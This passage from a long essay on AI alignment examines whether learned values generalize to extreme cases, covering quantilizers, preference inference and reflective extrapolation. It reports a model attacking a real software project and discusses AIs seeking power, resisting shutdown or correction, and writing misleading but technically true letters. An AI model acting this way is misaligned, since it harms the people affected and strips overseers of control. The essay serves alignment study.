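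His critics reply that models have already gained many new abilities, such as translating between languages, without losing their alignment training each time. A defender of Soares can answer that these were small steps, and that a large one would change much more about the system at once. The strength of the present evidence therefore depends on the size of future steps. If abilities grow gradually, developers can test a model's dispositions after each gain, while its mistakes are still small enough to correct. The July incident, in which a model attacked a real project, was one such opportunity, because people found out and could study why it happened. After a sudden large gain, the first test of an AI's dispositions might be a situation in which it could prevent anyone from correcting it.

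## Does an AI have to maximize its objective?

An AI does not have to maximize its objective. Exact maximization would require comparing every possible plan, which no physical system can do, and training doesn't reliably produce a system that attempts it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that approximation, estimation and optimization errors keep a trained model from perfectly satisfying its training objective. The damage from a flawed objective therefore depends on how the AI searches for plans and how far it searches. Several proposals would make the search less intense or stop it sooner. These allow the objective to be less accurate, but each depends on something else staying accurate in unfamiliar situations.

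### Values that steer the search

Alex Turner thinks the worry about extreme cases rests on a mistake about what values are. He describes values as influences on decisions that are active in some situations and not in others. Someone who values candy has thousands of small habits of thought, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning to get some when they are hungry. If a few habits disappeared, the person would still value candy. In his view, no part of their brain gives every possible future a candy score, so there is nothing for a search to maximize.

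He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares only about choosing plans she would rate as hard work. That child has a reason to look for plans that fool her, so her judgment has to be right about every plan the child could think of. Or she could raise a child who cares about working hard. This child may sometimes misjudge a plan, but has no reason to look for misleading ones, because being misled would mean getting less work done.

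An AI that values diamonds could be like the child who cares about hard work. Turner sketches a planner that starts with no plan, considers a few changes at a time and adopts one if it expects the change to lead to more diamonds. If the planner predicts that imagining a clever manipulator would trick it into a bad plan, it avoids imagining one, because the bad plan would lead to fewer diamonds. Turner compares the planner to a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this, he will stay away from the house.

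If Turner is right, a value doesn't have to withstand a search for whatever activates it most, so he thought Soares's test of the most face-like image was beside the point. The AI's basic concept of what it values must still generalize, and so must its ability to foresee which lines of thought will mislead it. Turner accepts that the concept matters. If "candy" were replaced with "flower" throughout someone's habits, they would eat flowers when hungry. He also agrees that a superintelligent AI that cared about paperclips and not about people would be deadly.

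### A slightly wrong value can steer too

The strongest reply came from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. He argued that an AI has to find very good plans to be of much use, and something has to select those plans. If training has instilled a slightly wrong value, the AI will competently pursue the wrong thing without fooling itself. For example, if the child learns to value difficult challenges instead of hard work, the child will enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, if the diamond AI's trainers reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" because the thought leads to diamonds at the time, the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

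Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, similarly argued that the AI sees the quartz as a brilliant way to get what it wants, while the programmer sees it as an exploit. Turner's argument gives an AI a reason to avoid mistakes by the standard of its own values, but Wentworth's bound concerns the gap between those values and the true objective. Byrnes added that scoring systems can also still work after losing a few parts. For example, a score that averaged a billion patterns would hardly change if someone deleted several of them.

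Considering only a few plans at a time does not avoid the problem either, because the effects of small selections multiply. If an AI picks the best of five changes ten times in a row, it can make a particular final plan up to 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) times as likely as random changes would.

An AI that doesn't want to cheat may still have reasons to explore borderline cases of its concepts. In another of Shah's examples, the diamond AI finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. It runs so many factories that a saving of 0.001 per cent matters, so it studies exactly how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Turner's account gives reason to think an AI is unlikely to deceive itself deliberately, but much less reason to think it will avoid errors that it would not regard as errors.

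### How a quantilizer works

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed limiting the search itself. Her design, the quantilizer, chooses an action in four steps:

1. Start from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a careful person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them.
2. Rank these actions by their proxy score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability.
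4. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer that can choose only among things the person might do.

Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so it also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose that once in a million decisions, human traders would choose a trade that crashes the market. Even if that trade were the most profitable one, a 0.01-quantilizer would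 choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions, whereas a maximizer would choose it every time.

The limit also applies to good actions. The table gives the average proxy score in standard deviations above the trusted average, assuming that proxy scores follow a bell curve. The last two columns show the highest possible chance of a disaster that trusted people would cause once in a million decisions, and of a breakthrough they would make once in a billion.

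| q | Average proxy score | Chance of disaster | Chance of breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | certain | 1 in 1,000 |

A 0.01-quantilizer can therefore produce work better than a person's usual standard, but it is unlikely to find a cure that no person would have found. An even chance of the breakthrough would require a q of about two in a billion, which is so small that the guarantee no longer limits the risk of the disaster. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm can guarantee a higher average score. For example, picking the best of 100 random actions can also make an action up to 100 times as likely, but its average score is only 2.51.

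The guarantee weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If an AI makes ten decisions with q = 0.01, a particular sequence can be up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was for the trusted person. The AI could instead apply the method once to whole ten-step plans, which restores the limit of 100 but gives it only one round of selection instead of ten.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another condition, a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Suppose half of a company's usual actions do hidden good worth 1,000 and the other half do hidden harm worth 1,000. The hidden effects cancel out on average, so the company's habits look safe. But if the harmful actions have the higher proxy scores, the top 1 per cent are all harmful. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure optimization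 gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games. In one, a simulated robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The system that maximized the proxy leaned over and fell. In all three games, maximizing the proxy gave poor true performance and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee.

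### Whom does the quantilizer trust?

A quantilizer needs its trusted distribution to generalize, because the guarantee only limits its risk relative to that distribution. If the trusted person would cause a disaster in 1 per cent of decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one every time. MIRI hopes that dangerous strategies, such as lowering cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness, will be very improbable under the distribution. The same hope applies to an old objection to mild optimization, that an AI told to do only well enough might build a maximizer to do the job. A quantilizer will rarely do that if the people it imitates would do so rarely enough, though a distribution based on AI researchers might be less safe because they may be more likely to build one.

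Developers would probably have to learn the distribution from examples, and a learned copy can be wrong about rare actions. Suppose a person would never sabotage a rival, but the copy was trained on too few examples to rule this out and gives sabotage a probability of one in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer based on the copy could choose sabotage once every 100 decisions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this weakness in training that uses a KL penalty to keep an AI close to a learned imitator. Such training roughly follows the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which follows the stricter rule "Don't do anything I might never do" and asks for help when it is unsure. This may leave the AI with few acceptable options, and people may have to keep answering its questions.

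One commenter noted that a quantilizer's model of a person could also be too accurate. It might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving no top 1 per cent of actions to choose from. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that training a quantilizer was an open problem. The discussion considered making AIs risk-averse instead, so that they value each further gain less. That risk aversion would have to generalize, and an AI might abandon it after further reasoning.

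### Caution about the unfamiliar

An AI can also score unfamiliar options low, as in the experiments where Yu and colleagues penalized unusual answers. The measure of unfamiliarity then has to generalize, instead of the reward model. That may be easier, since noticing that something is odd takes less knowledge than judging whether it is good.

However, mistakes do not always look odd. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), which studies best-of-n selection with 13 reward models, the errors among the top-scoring answers were polished rather than malformed. A measure of unfamiliarity could easily miss a wrong answer that reads like a normal good one. It would also penalize an excellent plan for being new.

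### Asking first

Byrnes suggested that an AI could ask people before doing anything drastic and irreversible. If it understood and respected people's wish to stay in control, they could correct its other mistakes later, even after a sudden jump in its abilities. Turner liked this suggestion because people would keep steering the future through the AI, so its values would not need to include everything people care about.

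The AI would need to recognize which steps are irreversible, and people would need to give the right answers, which can be hard. In Shah's example, an AI proposes to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. Nobody can judge that plan from its description, so reviewers would need to see the reasoning behind it, and perhaps how the AI was trained.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formalizes deference mathematically. The agent learns several safety values separately, and the paper proves that if errors in learning and planning are small, the probability of violating any of these values is bounded. The proof covers agents that create further agents, and it assumes that the humans are at least mildly vigilant. Because it averages the squared learning errors, the learned parts still have to be accurate in the situations the agent actually reaches.

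### Changing the proxy

Shah's answer to weak evaluators is to improve them as the AI improves. A good evaluator would approve plans to make itself wiser and reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without strengthening the evaluator to match. At each stage, it would only have to be right about the plans the current AI can devise and about which changes would make the AI too capable for it to evaluate. If it missed one such change, all its later judgments would be unreliable.

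Neth discusses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more mathematical way to change the proxy. At each moment, the designers calculate how much value they would add by spending slightly more of the budget on each feature. The proxy then includes the features where this would add the most and the least value, and everything else stays fixed. In Neth's example with x = 4 and y = 2, one more unit of the budget adds about 0.09 of x or 0.36 of y. The designers should therefore move resources from x to y until both reach 3.32, the best state.

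This works under the compactness condition, but it requires the designers to measure every feature and its effect on true value. As Neth observes, people use proxies because they can't do that. Using several proxies helps only if together they include everything that matters.

### Stopping when things get worse

In Neth's "chill optimization", people build the best proxy they can, optimize it, and stop as soon as true value starts to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, not how good they are. This might not lead to the best outcome, and true value might fall from the start, but people would avoid the long decline that follows overoptimization.

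This approach requires people's ability to tell whether things are getting better or worse to generalize to new situations, and it can fail if they react late. Most of the damage in Neth's example comes at the very end, so people who noticed the decline slightly late could already have lost most of what they had gained. Neth adds that value might fall because of a natural disaster or somebody else's sabotage, so people also have to work out whether the optimizer caused the decline. The AI also has to let them switch it off, a problem Neth considers more tractable than designing a perfect proxy.

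Developers can't avoid these difficulties by fixing a safe amount of search in advance. *Whether or Where?* reports a test in which a reward model, Eurus, chose among candidate answers to a set of programming problems. With 32 candidates from a Llama model, the success rate was 1.1 percentage points below its peak. With 32 from Claude 3 Haiku, it was 17.8 points below. The problems and the reward model were the same, so the safe amount of search depends on which model writes the answers.

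*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes from the same uncertainty that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. It argues that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, and that a capable AI might work to prevent correction before people know they have passed it. But if nobody can locate the breaking point, it is also hard to say where the limit should be.

### How much extremity does fragility require?

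The answer depends on how wrong the AI's values are and how many options it searches. Carlsmith considers an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly wrong concept of each, and he leaves open where the threshold lies.

Suppose such an AI's concept of honesty rules out only false statements, when people also want it not to mislead them. This error will rarely show if the AI writes one ordinary letter to a customer. But if it uses the same concept to search a million letters for the most persuasive one with no false statements, the letter it picks may well be misleading.

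In his later essay on how human-like an AI's motives must be, Carlsmith argues that developers can avoid much of this danger by not building AIs that optimize the long-term future according to their own values. He prefers AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a refusal applies to actions rather than results, so an AI that refuses to lie will not tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. The AI's concepts can be strange, as long as they lead it to refuse in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Image classifiers are useful despite their odd mistakes for much the same reason.

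The refusal then has to generalize, but Carlsmith notes that an AI still pursuing some long-term goal may find a harmful route that its prohibitions don't cover. An AI forbidden to lie, for example, may take power without lying. The more routes it has, the less any list of prohibitions helps. Carlsmith therefore also wants to restrict AIs' opportunities, and he is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability. He thinks relying on alien motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

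*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a robot with random controls, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective and rearranges the world. The paper gives mathematical conditions under which almost any fixed objective that rewards outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

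The theorem assumes that a capable agent knows its environment and picks the best policy for its proxy. It also assumes that the designers choose the proxy without adapting it to what the agent turns out to be able to do. The result is a strong argument against choosing an objective once and leaving an AI to maximize it as the AI becomes more capable. It does not cover Shah's proposal to keep improving the evaluator, or an AI that judges actions directly.

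### Competition and unintended extremes

Competition may keep developers from choosing mild designs. A company that reduces q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises its average proxy score from 2.67 to 3.96, and customers will notice the better results. The limit on expected harm also rises a hundredfold, but if the harm is a rare disaster, people may not notice any increase in harm for years. As Byrnes pointed out, the more groups build advanced AI, the more likely one of them is to build an AI with a drive to control everything, and the milder AIs would then have to defend against it.

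Competition also rewards restraint to some extent. Grace observes that employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Carlsmith argues that businesses want results over a few years rather than the best possible use of every galaxy, and have good reason to want AIs that obey instructions. But he accepts that an AI that can't break the law will find it harder to make money where it could have done so without being caught. The incentive to optimize harder is therefore strongest where the resulting harm is hardest to detect.

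A powerful AI might also reach extremes without trying to maximize anything. *Aspiration-Based, Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* calls for much more work on AIs that have no objective function to maximize. A sceptical commenter on such designs imagined an AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips. This goal is limited, but the AI would still want to be as certain as possible of achieving it. People would shut it down if they learned of the goal, so its surest option might be to eliminate them.

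*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this concern to quantilizers. An agent usually has many more possible outcomes if it stays switched on than if it is shut down. The paper proves that, under most ways of assigning values to outcomes, a quantilizer is at least as likely to pick from a suitably larger set of outcomes as from a smaller one. But the proof assumes the quantilizer starts from a distribution where every outcome is equally likely. If the distribution were based on what careful people do, seizing power would be very rare to begin with, and the quantilizer could make it at most 1/q times as likely.

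An AI can go to extremes in pursuit of a limited goal, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real software project. The model seems to have arrived at the attack by looking for a way past each obstacle in turn, so limiting how many plans it compared at each step might not have stopped it.

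## Is there a right answer about what human values imply in extreme cases?

Many extreme cases may have no single right answer. A proxy generalizes well if it stays close to the true objective, u, in unfamiliar situations, but this makes sense only if u has a definite value there. Wentworth conceded in 2024 that it might not. Asked how his point about approximation changed the conclusions of Carlsmith's essay on fragility, he replied that far from familiar cases, two agents may disagree widely about what would satisfy the values of one of them. In the hard version of the problem, he added, it isn't clear what an agent's values would mean there, even according to that agent.

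The proof of the 2ε bound still holds, but it takes u as given. If people could extend their values to a new situation in several equally reasonable ways, a proxy might be close to one extension and far from another.

### When familiar ideas come apart

In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) starts from the observation that although arm strength and grip strength are correlated, the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. "Strength" is a useful word because different kinds of strength usually go together, but it becomes ambiguous when someone asks who is the strongest of all.

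He thinks happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. A child learns the word "happiness" from easy examples, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. These examples don't determine whether the word refers to life satisfaction, positive emotion or meaning. Two people could learn slightly different concepts, agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never notice the difference.

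Well-being illustrates what happens when someone optimizes for such a concept. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, and preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Both normally favour good health, but Forethought points out that with enough technology, the best life by hedonist standards might become a state of uniform bliss in which the person hardly wants anything. The scores below are invented to illustrate this.

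| Life | Score under hedonism | Score under preference theory |
|---|---|---|
| In prison, with chronic pain | 5 | 6 |
| Poor and often ill | 30 | 28 |
| The same person, cured | 50 | 51 |
| Rich, healthy and loved | 80 | 79 |
| One perfect moment of bliss, repeated for ever | 1,000 | 0 |
| Endless hard-won success, with little pleasure | 20 | 1,000 |
| A very long life of joy and success | 400 | 400 |

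Suppose an AI learns about well-being from people's ratings of the first four lives. The two theories rank these lives in the same order and never differ by more than 2 points, so the AI could learn little about which theory people held, and they might not know themselves. But the theories differ by 1,000 points on a universe filled with minds that repeat one moment of bliss.

No proxy can be close to both theories. A proxy that scored the life of bliss at 500 would be off by 500 under either theory, and any other score would be further off under one of them. In general, if two versions of u differ by D at some outcome, every proxy is off by at least D/2 under one version. The 2ε bound then allows a loss of D, which in this example is the whole value of the best life. More ratings of ordinary lives would not reduce this error.

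An AI could still protect people against the worst mistakes by scoring each life with whichever theory rates it lower. It would then never overrate a life under either theory. It would choose the last life in the table, which is about five times as good as the best ordinary life under both theories but 600 points short of the best possible life under each. This method requires a list of the theories to consider and a common scale for comparing them. Adding a theory that gives every unfamiliar life a score of zero would make the AI choose the ordinary rich life again.

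Alexander admits that the comparison with strength understates the problem in ethics. The person with the strongest grip still has fairly strong arms. But if a utilitarian's ideal universe were full of rats on heroin, a religious believer would consider it an abomination, not a close second to a universe full of worship. He compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then go to opposite ends of the region. Morally, he wants to follow all the lines at once, so a future that followed any one of them to its end would seem awful to him.

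*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* argues that two parts of happiness, positive emotion and meaning, conflict well before the extremes. The most meaningful life is a constant struggle for an important goal, so people have to give up positive emotion to get more meaning. This can't be true of every life, because the prisoner in constant pain probably has little of either. But where it is true, people's ordinary choices between comfort and purpose would show how much weight they give to each, which would help anyone trying to learn human values.

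### What behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI cannot work out which version of u is a person's from behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what that person would do in every situation. The AI has to explain the behaviour as the product of a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and weakness). Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce identical behaviour.

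Consider a woman who tells everyone she wants to stop smoking, and buys a packet of cigarettes every day. Each of these explanations fits everything she does:

- She wants to stop, but her addiction usually wins.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, including telling people that she wants to stop, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

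Any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. So if the AI assumes nothing about how people plan, it can't rule out any set of values from their behaviour. Whatever it then does on a person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the maximum value it could lose.

The usual way to choose between theories that fit the same data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This doesn't help, for the following reason:

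1. Any correct explanation contains enough information to work out the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function.
2. Once a program has the behaviour, it needs only a few more lines to construct one of the absurd explanations, such as "she wants to do exactly what she does".
3. So the absurd explanations are almost as short as the shortest correct explanation, or are themselves the shortest.

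Reversing a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. If "she wants to stop smoking but usually gives in to her addiction" fits her behavior, so does an explanation in which she wants to keep smoking and her mind works against whatever she wants. An AI that accepted the second explanation would try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human irrationality in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how large each such bias is. It also depends on judgments that vary between cultures and can change within one person with the order of the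 questions. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character.

The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful, so nobody needs to choose between them. An AI that acts for the smoker does have to choose between explanations, because one implies that it should hide her cigarettes and another that it should buy her more.

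The result is compatible with people having values that others can learn. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake, and that these don't come from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people usually mean what they say about their own wishes. Language models can pick up many of these assumptions from human writing, which may be why they seldom misunderstand ordinary requests. But the assumptions concern ordinary situations, and Alexander argues that agreement there doesn't determine what people would say about a universe of bliss.

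### Extending values to new situations

Armstrong has since made this the centre of his research, which he calls value generalization or value extrapolation. He observes that people define goals such as "save lives" or "prevent human suffering" using their current picture of the world. New technology can break that picture, a problem he calls model splintering. For example, "prevent human suffering" is clear enough in a hospital, but it is much less clear how it applies to an imperfect computer copy of a person, a group of people who share one mind, or a new kind of being that has human feelings but inhuman preferences.

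Armstrong doesn't think better definitions can remove this uncertainty. Suppose developers want an AI to act only on "uncoerced feedback from a reliably informed human". Pointing a gun at someone is obviously coercion. But most parents would want an AI to shout "do this or your child will die, there's no time to explain" if the danger were real. They would not want it to create the danger, or to let it develop when it could have acted sooner. Deciding what counts as coercion soon involves many other values. An AI loyal only to people's present values might even lead them into situations where it could manipulate them, if nothing they believe now would classify what it did as manipulation.

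Armstrong wants an AI that extends values to new situations at least as well as people would. Frodo, in *The Lord of the Rings*, understood without being told that renaming his house "Mount Doom" and throwing the ring into the fireplace wouldn't count as throwing it into Mount Doom. Armstrong accepts that there may be no single best way to extend a value, but says that many ways are terrible and some are clearly better than others. This gives "generalize well" a useful meaning even without a complete u. Every reasonable version of human values gives a very low score to a universe of paperclips, so a proxy that rates it highly is wrong. But two of Yudkowsky's original examples, endless repetition and the experience machine, are outcomes that some thoughtful people would accept, and an AI that extended values as well as people do would inherit that disagreement.

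Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years, thinks people's ignorance of their own values is a bigger problem than the complexity or fragility of those values. This ignorance is especially severe for the unfamiliar situations that the future will bring, so he asks how designers could specify those values or how an AI could learn them. A common answer is that the AI could learn how people prefer to think about such questions, but Dai replies that people don't already have such preferences. Working out which kinds of deliberation lead to good results would be a large and difficult project in philosophy and social science. He fears that advanced AI may be humanity's last good chance to get this right, and that the world could be stuck with any remaining errors.

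Rohin Shah would rather have AI systems that try to help people than systems that guess people's values and then optimize for them. A personal assistant can help without knowing everything their employer values. Wentworth answered that "helping" depends on ideas that are just as hard to define, such as what it means to want something. Shah's suggestion seems stronger for the near future, when an assistant can ask about each new situation, but it leaves open Dai's question of how the employer should decide.

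### What people would want on reflection

The most common proposal is to treat the values a person would hold after reflection as their true values. Yudkowsky applied this idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider which box he would choose if he knew this. Yudkowsky then extends the idea from one missing fact to everything that might change people's minds. He proposes that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together.

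He expected that this process might not always give a definite answer, and named three things to measure:

- Spread is how unpredictable someone's future wishes are.
- Muddle is how far they contradict each other, as when someone wants a banana only if they don't get one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about other things. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to require it. Suppose the extrapolation suggests that, after changing almost beyond recognition, we would probably value cheesecake enormously for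 reasons we can't understand now. That is a good reason to stop anyone destroying today's cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

This is a sensible way to handle a true objective that is definite in some places and not in others. The result also depends on how the programmers set up the extrapolation. Yudkowsky hoped that they would need only a roughly satisfactory method, because the AI could then work out what better method people would want. But he didn't claim to know whether different starting methods would lead to much the same final method or to different ones, each satisfactory by its own standards.

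Forethought doubts that more reflection will generally lead people to the same moral views. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot are still close, whatever directions they took, but even a one-degree difference in direction would put them about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, people may agree as much as they do now because they have done very little moral reflection so far. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, which probably cause a good deal of moral disagreement. But people who start from different values, or trust different advisers, could still reach different conclusions without making any mistake.

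The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together. If some moral arguments are convincing from every starting point, long reflection could reduce disagreement. Experiments provide only weak evidence either way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which the order of questions changed how people described their values, and hearing an argument changed participants' minds about what was rational. This shows that the path matters over an hour or so, but the effects might fade over a thousand years of careful thought.

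Longer or better deliberation would also not remove the need to choose how to deliberate. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. One problem is that you need values to decide which version of yourself counts as ideal, which makes the view circular. Another is that many idealized versions may be equally good candidates and disagree with one another, which leaves the answer indeterminate. Carlsmith concludes that unless reflection happens to converge, this view can't provide a single authoritative standard. People can consult imagined wiser selves, but they have to decide how much to trust each one, and in doing so they partly create their values.

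If he is right, some questions about extreme cases have no answer until someone makes a decision. A developer could not check a proxy against the true objective in those cases, because the decision would partly determine what the true objective is. Yudkowsky said something similar about his own proposal. He thought a single unifying moral theory was quite unlikely, so people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

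Moral realists disagree, because they think that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Extreme cases would then have right answers, but people might be unable to find them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the argument that natural selection shaped human values without regard for moral truth. On this argument, someone with a moral belief is like someone who believes something about where baobab trees grow because they took a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might be true, but they have no good reason to think so. Dale and Saad call such arguments extremely controversial. They also note that the error might be small, in which case an AI aligned with human values would miss the moral truth but still produce tolerable results. As with any other proxy, however, an error that is small in familiar cases may be large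 in extreme ones.

### Other people's utopias

Even if reflection gave everyone definite values, different people might end up with different ones. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what value fragility would then imply about other people. The argument from extremal Goodhart includes no threshold for how different two objectives must be before extreme optimization makes them diverge, and it does not require either objective to belong to a machine.

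Carlsmith compares two kinds of utilitarian: those who want as much happiness as possible and those who care only about reducing suffering. They have similar brains and ways of thinking, and even read the same blogs. But given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second would be content to leave it empty. The first group might also disagree so much about exactly what perfect pleasure is that each faction would see the others' universes as nearly worthless. Many people care most about themselves and their own families, so their ideal futures conflict even if their values have the same form.

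Soares predicts that an AI's tangle of drives will settle into the wrong goals as it reflects, because the result depends on small details. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should trust nobody else with great power, and not even yourself tomorrow, because a book or a love affair might change your values slightly. Carlsmith does not hold this view, but he presents it as where the premises lead unless something else stops them.

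This widens value fragility but does not refute it, since an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. To refute it, you would need good reason to believe that other people's ideal futures would be good by your standards even though their values differed from yours. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. But most of the evidence for trusting other people's values comes from ordinary life, where nearly all moral views agree and nobody has the power to rearrange a galaxy.

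It also matters why the futures other people would create would be good. If people converge on the same values because they share bodies, genes and upbringing, their agreement is weak evidence about AI, which shares none of these. If they keep different values and would still be happy with the futures others would create, then small differences in values don't always lead to a bad future, and an AI with slightly different values might be tolerable. Carlsmith suggests looking at human disagreements for this kind of evidence.

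A commenter on the essay objected that the argument would make ordinary population growth a disaster. Each new person has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reply to the idea that every powerful stranger is a threat, but it doesn't refute value fragility, because population growth doesn't give anyone the power to optimize the whole future for a single set of values.

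Carlsmith thinks the comparison makes AI risk look more like a problem about the balance of power than one about values. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and mutual dependence stop any of them from imposing a personal utopia on the rest. He warns that having many powerful agents is not enough, because a world divided among AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks would have no place for people unless someone who cared about people had enough power to protect them.

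Forethought also doubts that everyone will come to agree, and thinks a mostly great future is more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade between people who want different things. MacAskill had estimated that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent after working through the arguments about agreement and trade.

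## Can good generalization be established before it is relied on?

People can establish good generalization for some narrow problems, where they can state exactly what they want and prove that a system delivers it. Nobody can yet do this for an AI that has learned its values from data. Such an AI might still generalize well, even if nobody can know this in advance.

### A prediction or a guarantee?

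Rohin Shah and Wentworth argued about this in the comments on Grace's 2019 post on the complexity and fragility of value. Wentworth had said that nobody knows how to measure whether two descriptions of value are close. Shah answered that machine learning is good at learning such measures. He said that any simple mathematical rule for recognizing speech or objects would also be fragile, but trained networks can recognize both. He attributed their strange mistakes to limited data. He thought that a network that had touch and sound as well as pictures, and could act on the world and observe the results, would learn roughly the human concept of a tree, though perhaps not of a Christmas tree.

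Wentworth agreed that networks would get very good at predicting images, but argued that for safety an AI's concepts also have to match people's, so that it treats two things as similar whenever people do. He accepted that a network trained on richer data would probably have a concept of a tree that looked right to humans. He did not expect this to carry over to values, because people don't understand what values are and could not tell whether a network had learned the right concept. But if someone had a method for checking whether a network's concept of a tree matched people's, he would expect it to work for values too.

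Shah said he was predicting what would happen, not claiming that anyone could verify it. Wentworth replied that he generally regards what nobody can verify as "completely useless for AI safety". He said that hoping to build something that just happens to be safe is simply called AI. He would accept reasoning from strong enough prior knowledge as well as mathematical proof.

Another commenter objected that the point of safety research is to save the world, and that if this happens, it doesn't matter whether anyone verified it beforehand. Wentworth answered with the analogy of an engineer responsible for the safety of what will be the world's largest bridge by a wide margin. An assistant who has studied millions of existing bridges, including earlier record-holders, reports that a scaled-up standard design will probably stand. Wentworth would still not build it until someone had simulated it.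 Past bridges are a poor guide to one so much larger, and a simulation relies on mechanics that engineers understand in detail.

The analogy is a good reason to want verification, but it doesn't show that unverified predictions are useless. Shah pointed out that these predictions help researchers decide what to work on. If Wentworth believed that unverified AI would almost certainly end in disaster, Shah wanted to hear why. A simulation also depends on generalization, since engineers assume that the laws of mechanics will hold in a structure nobody has built. They have excellent grounds for that assumption, and the dispute is about whether anyone has comparable grounds for trusting an AI's values.

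### What a test leaves open

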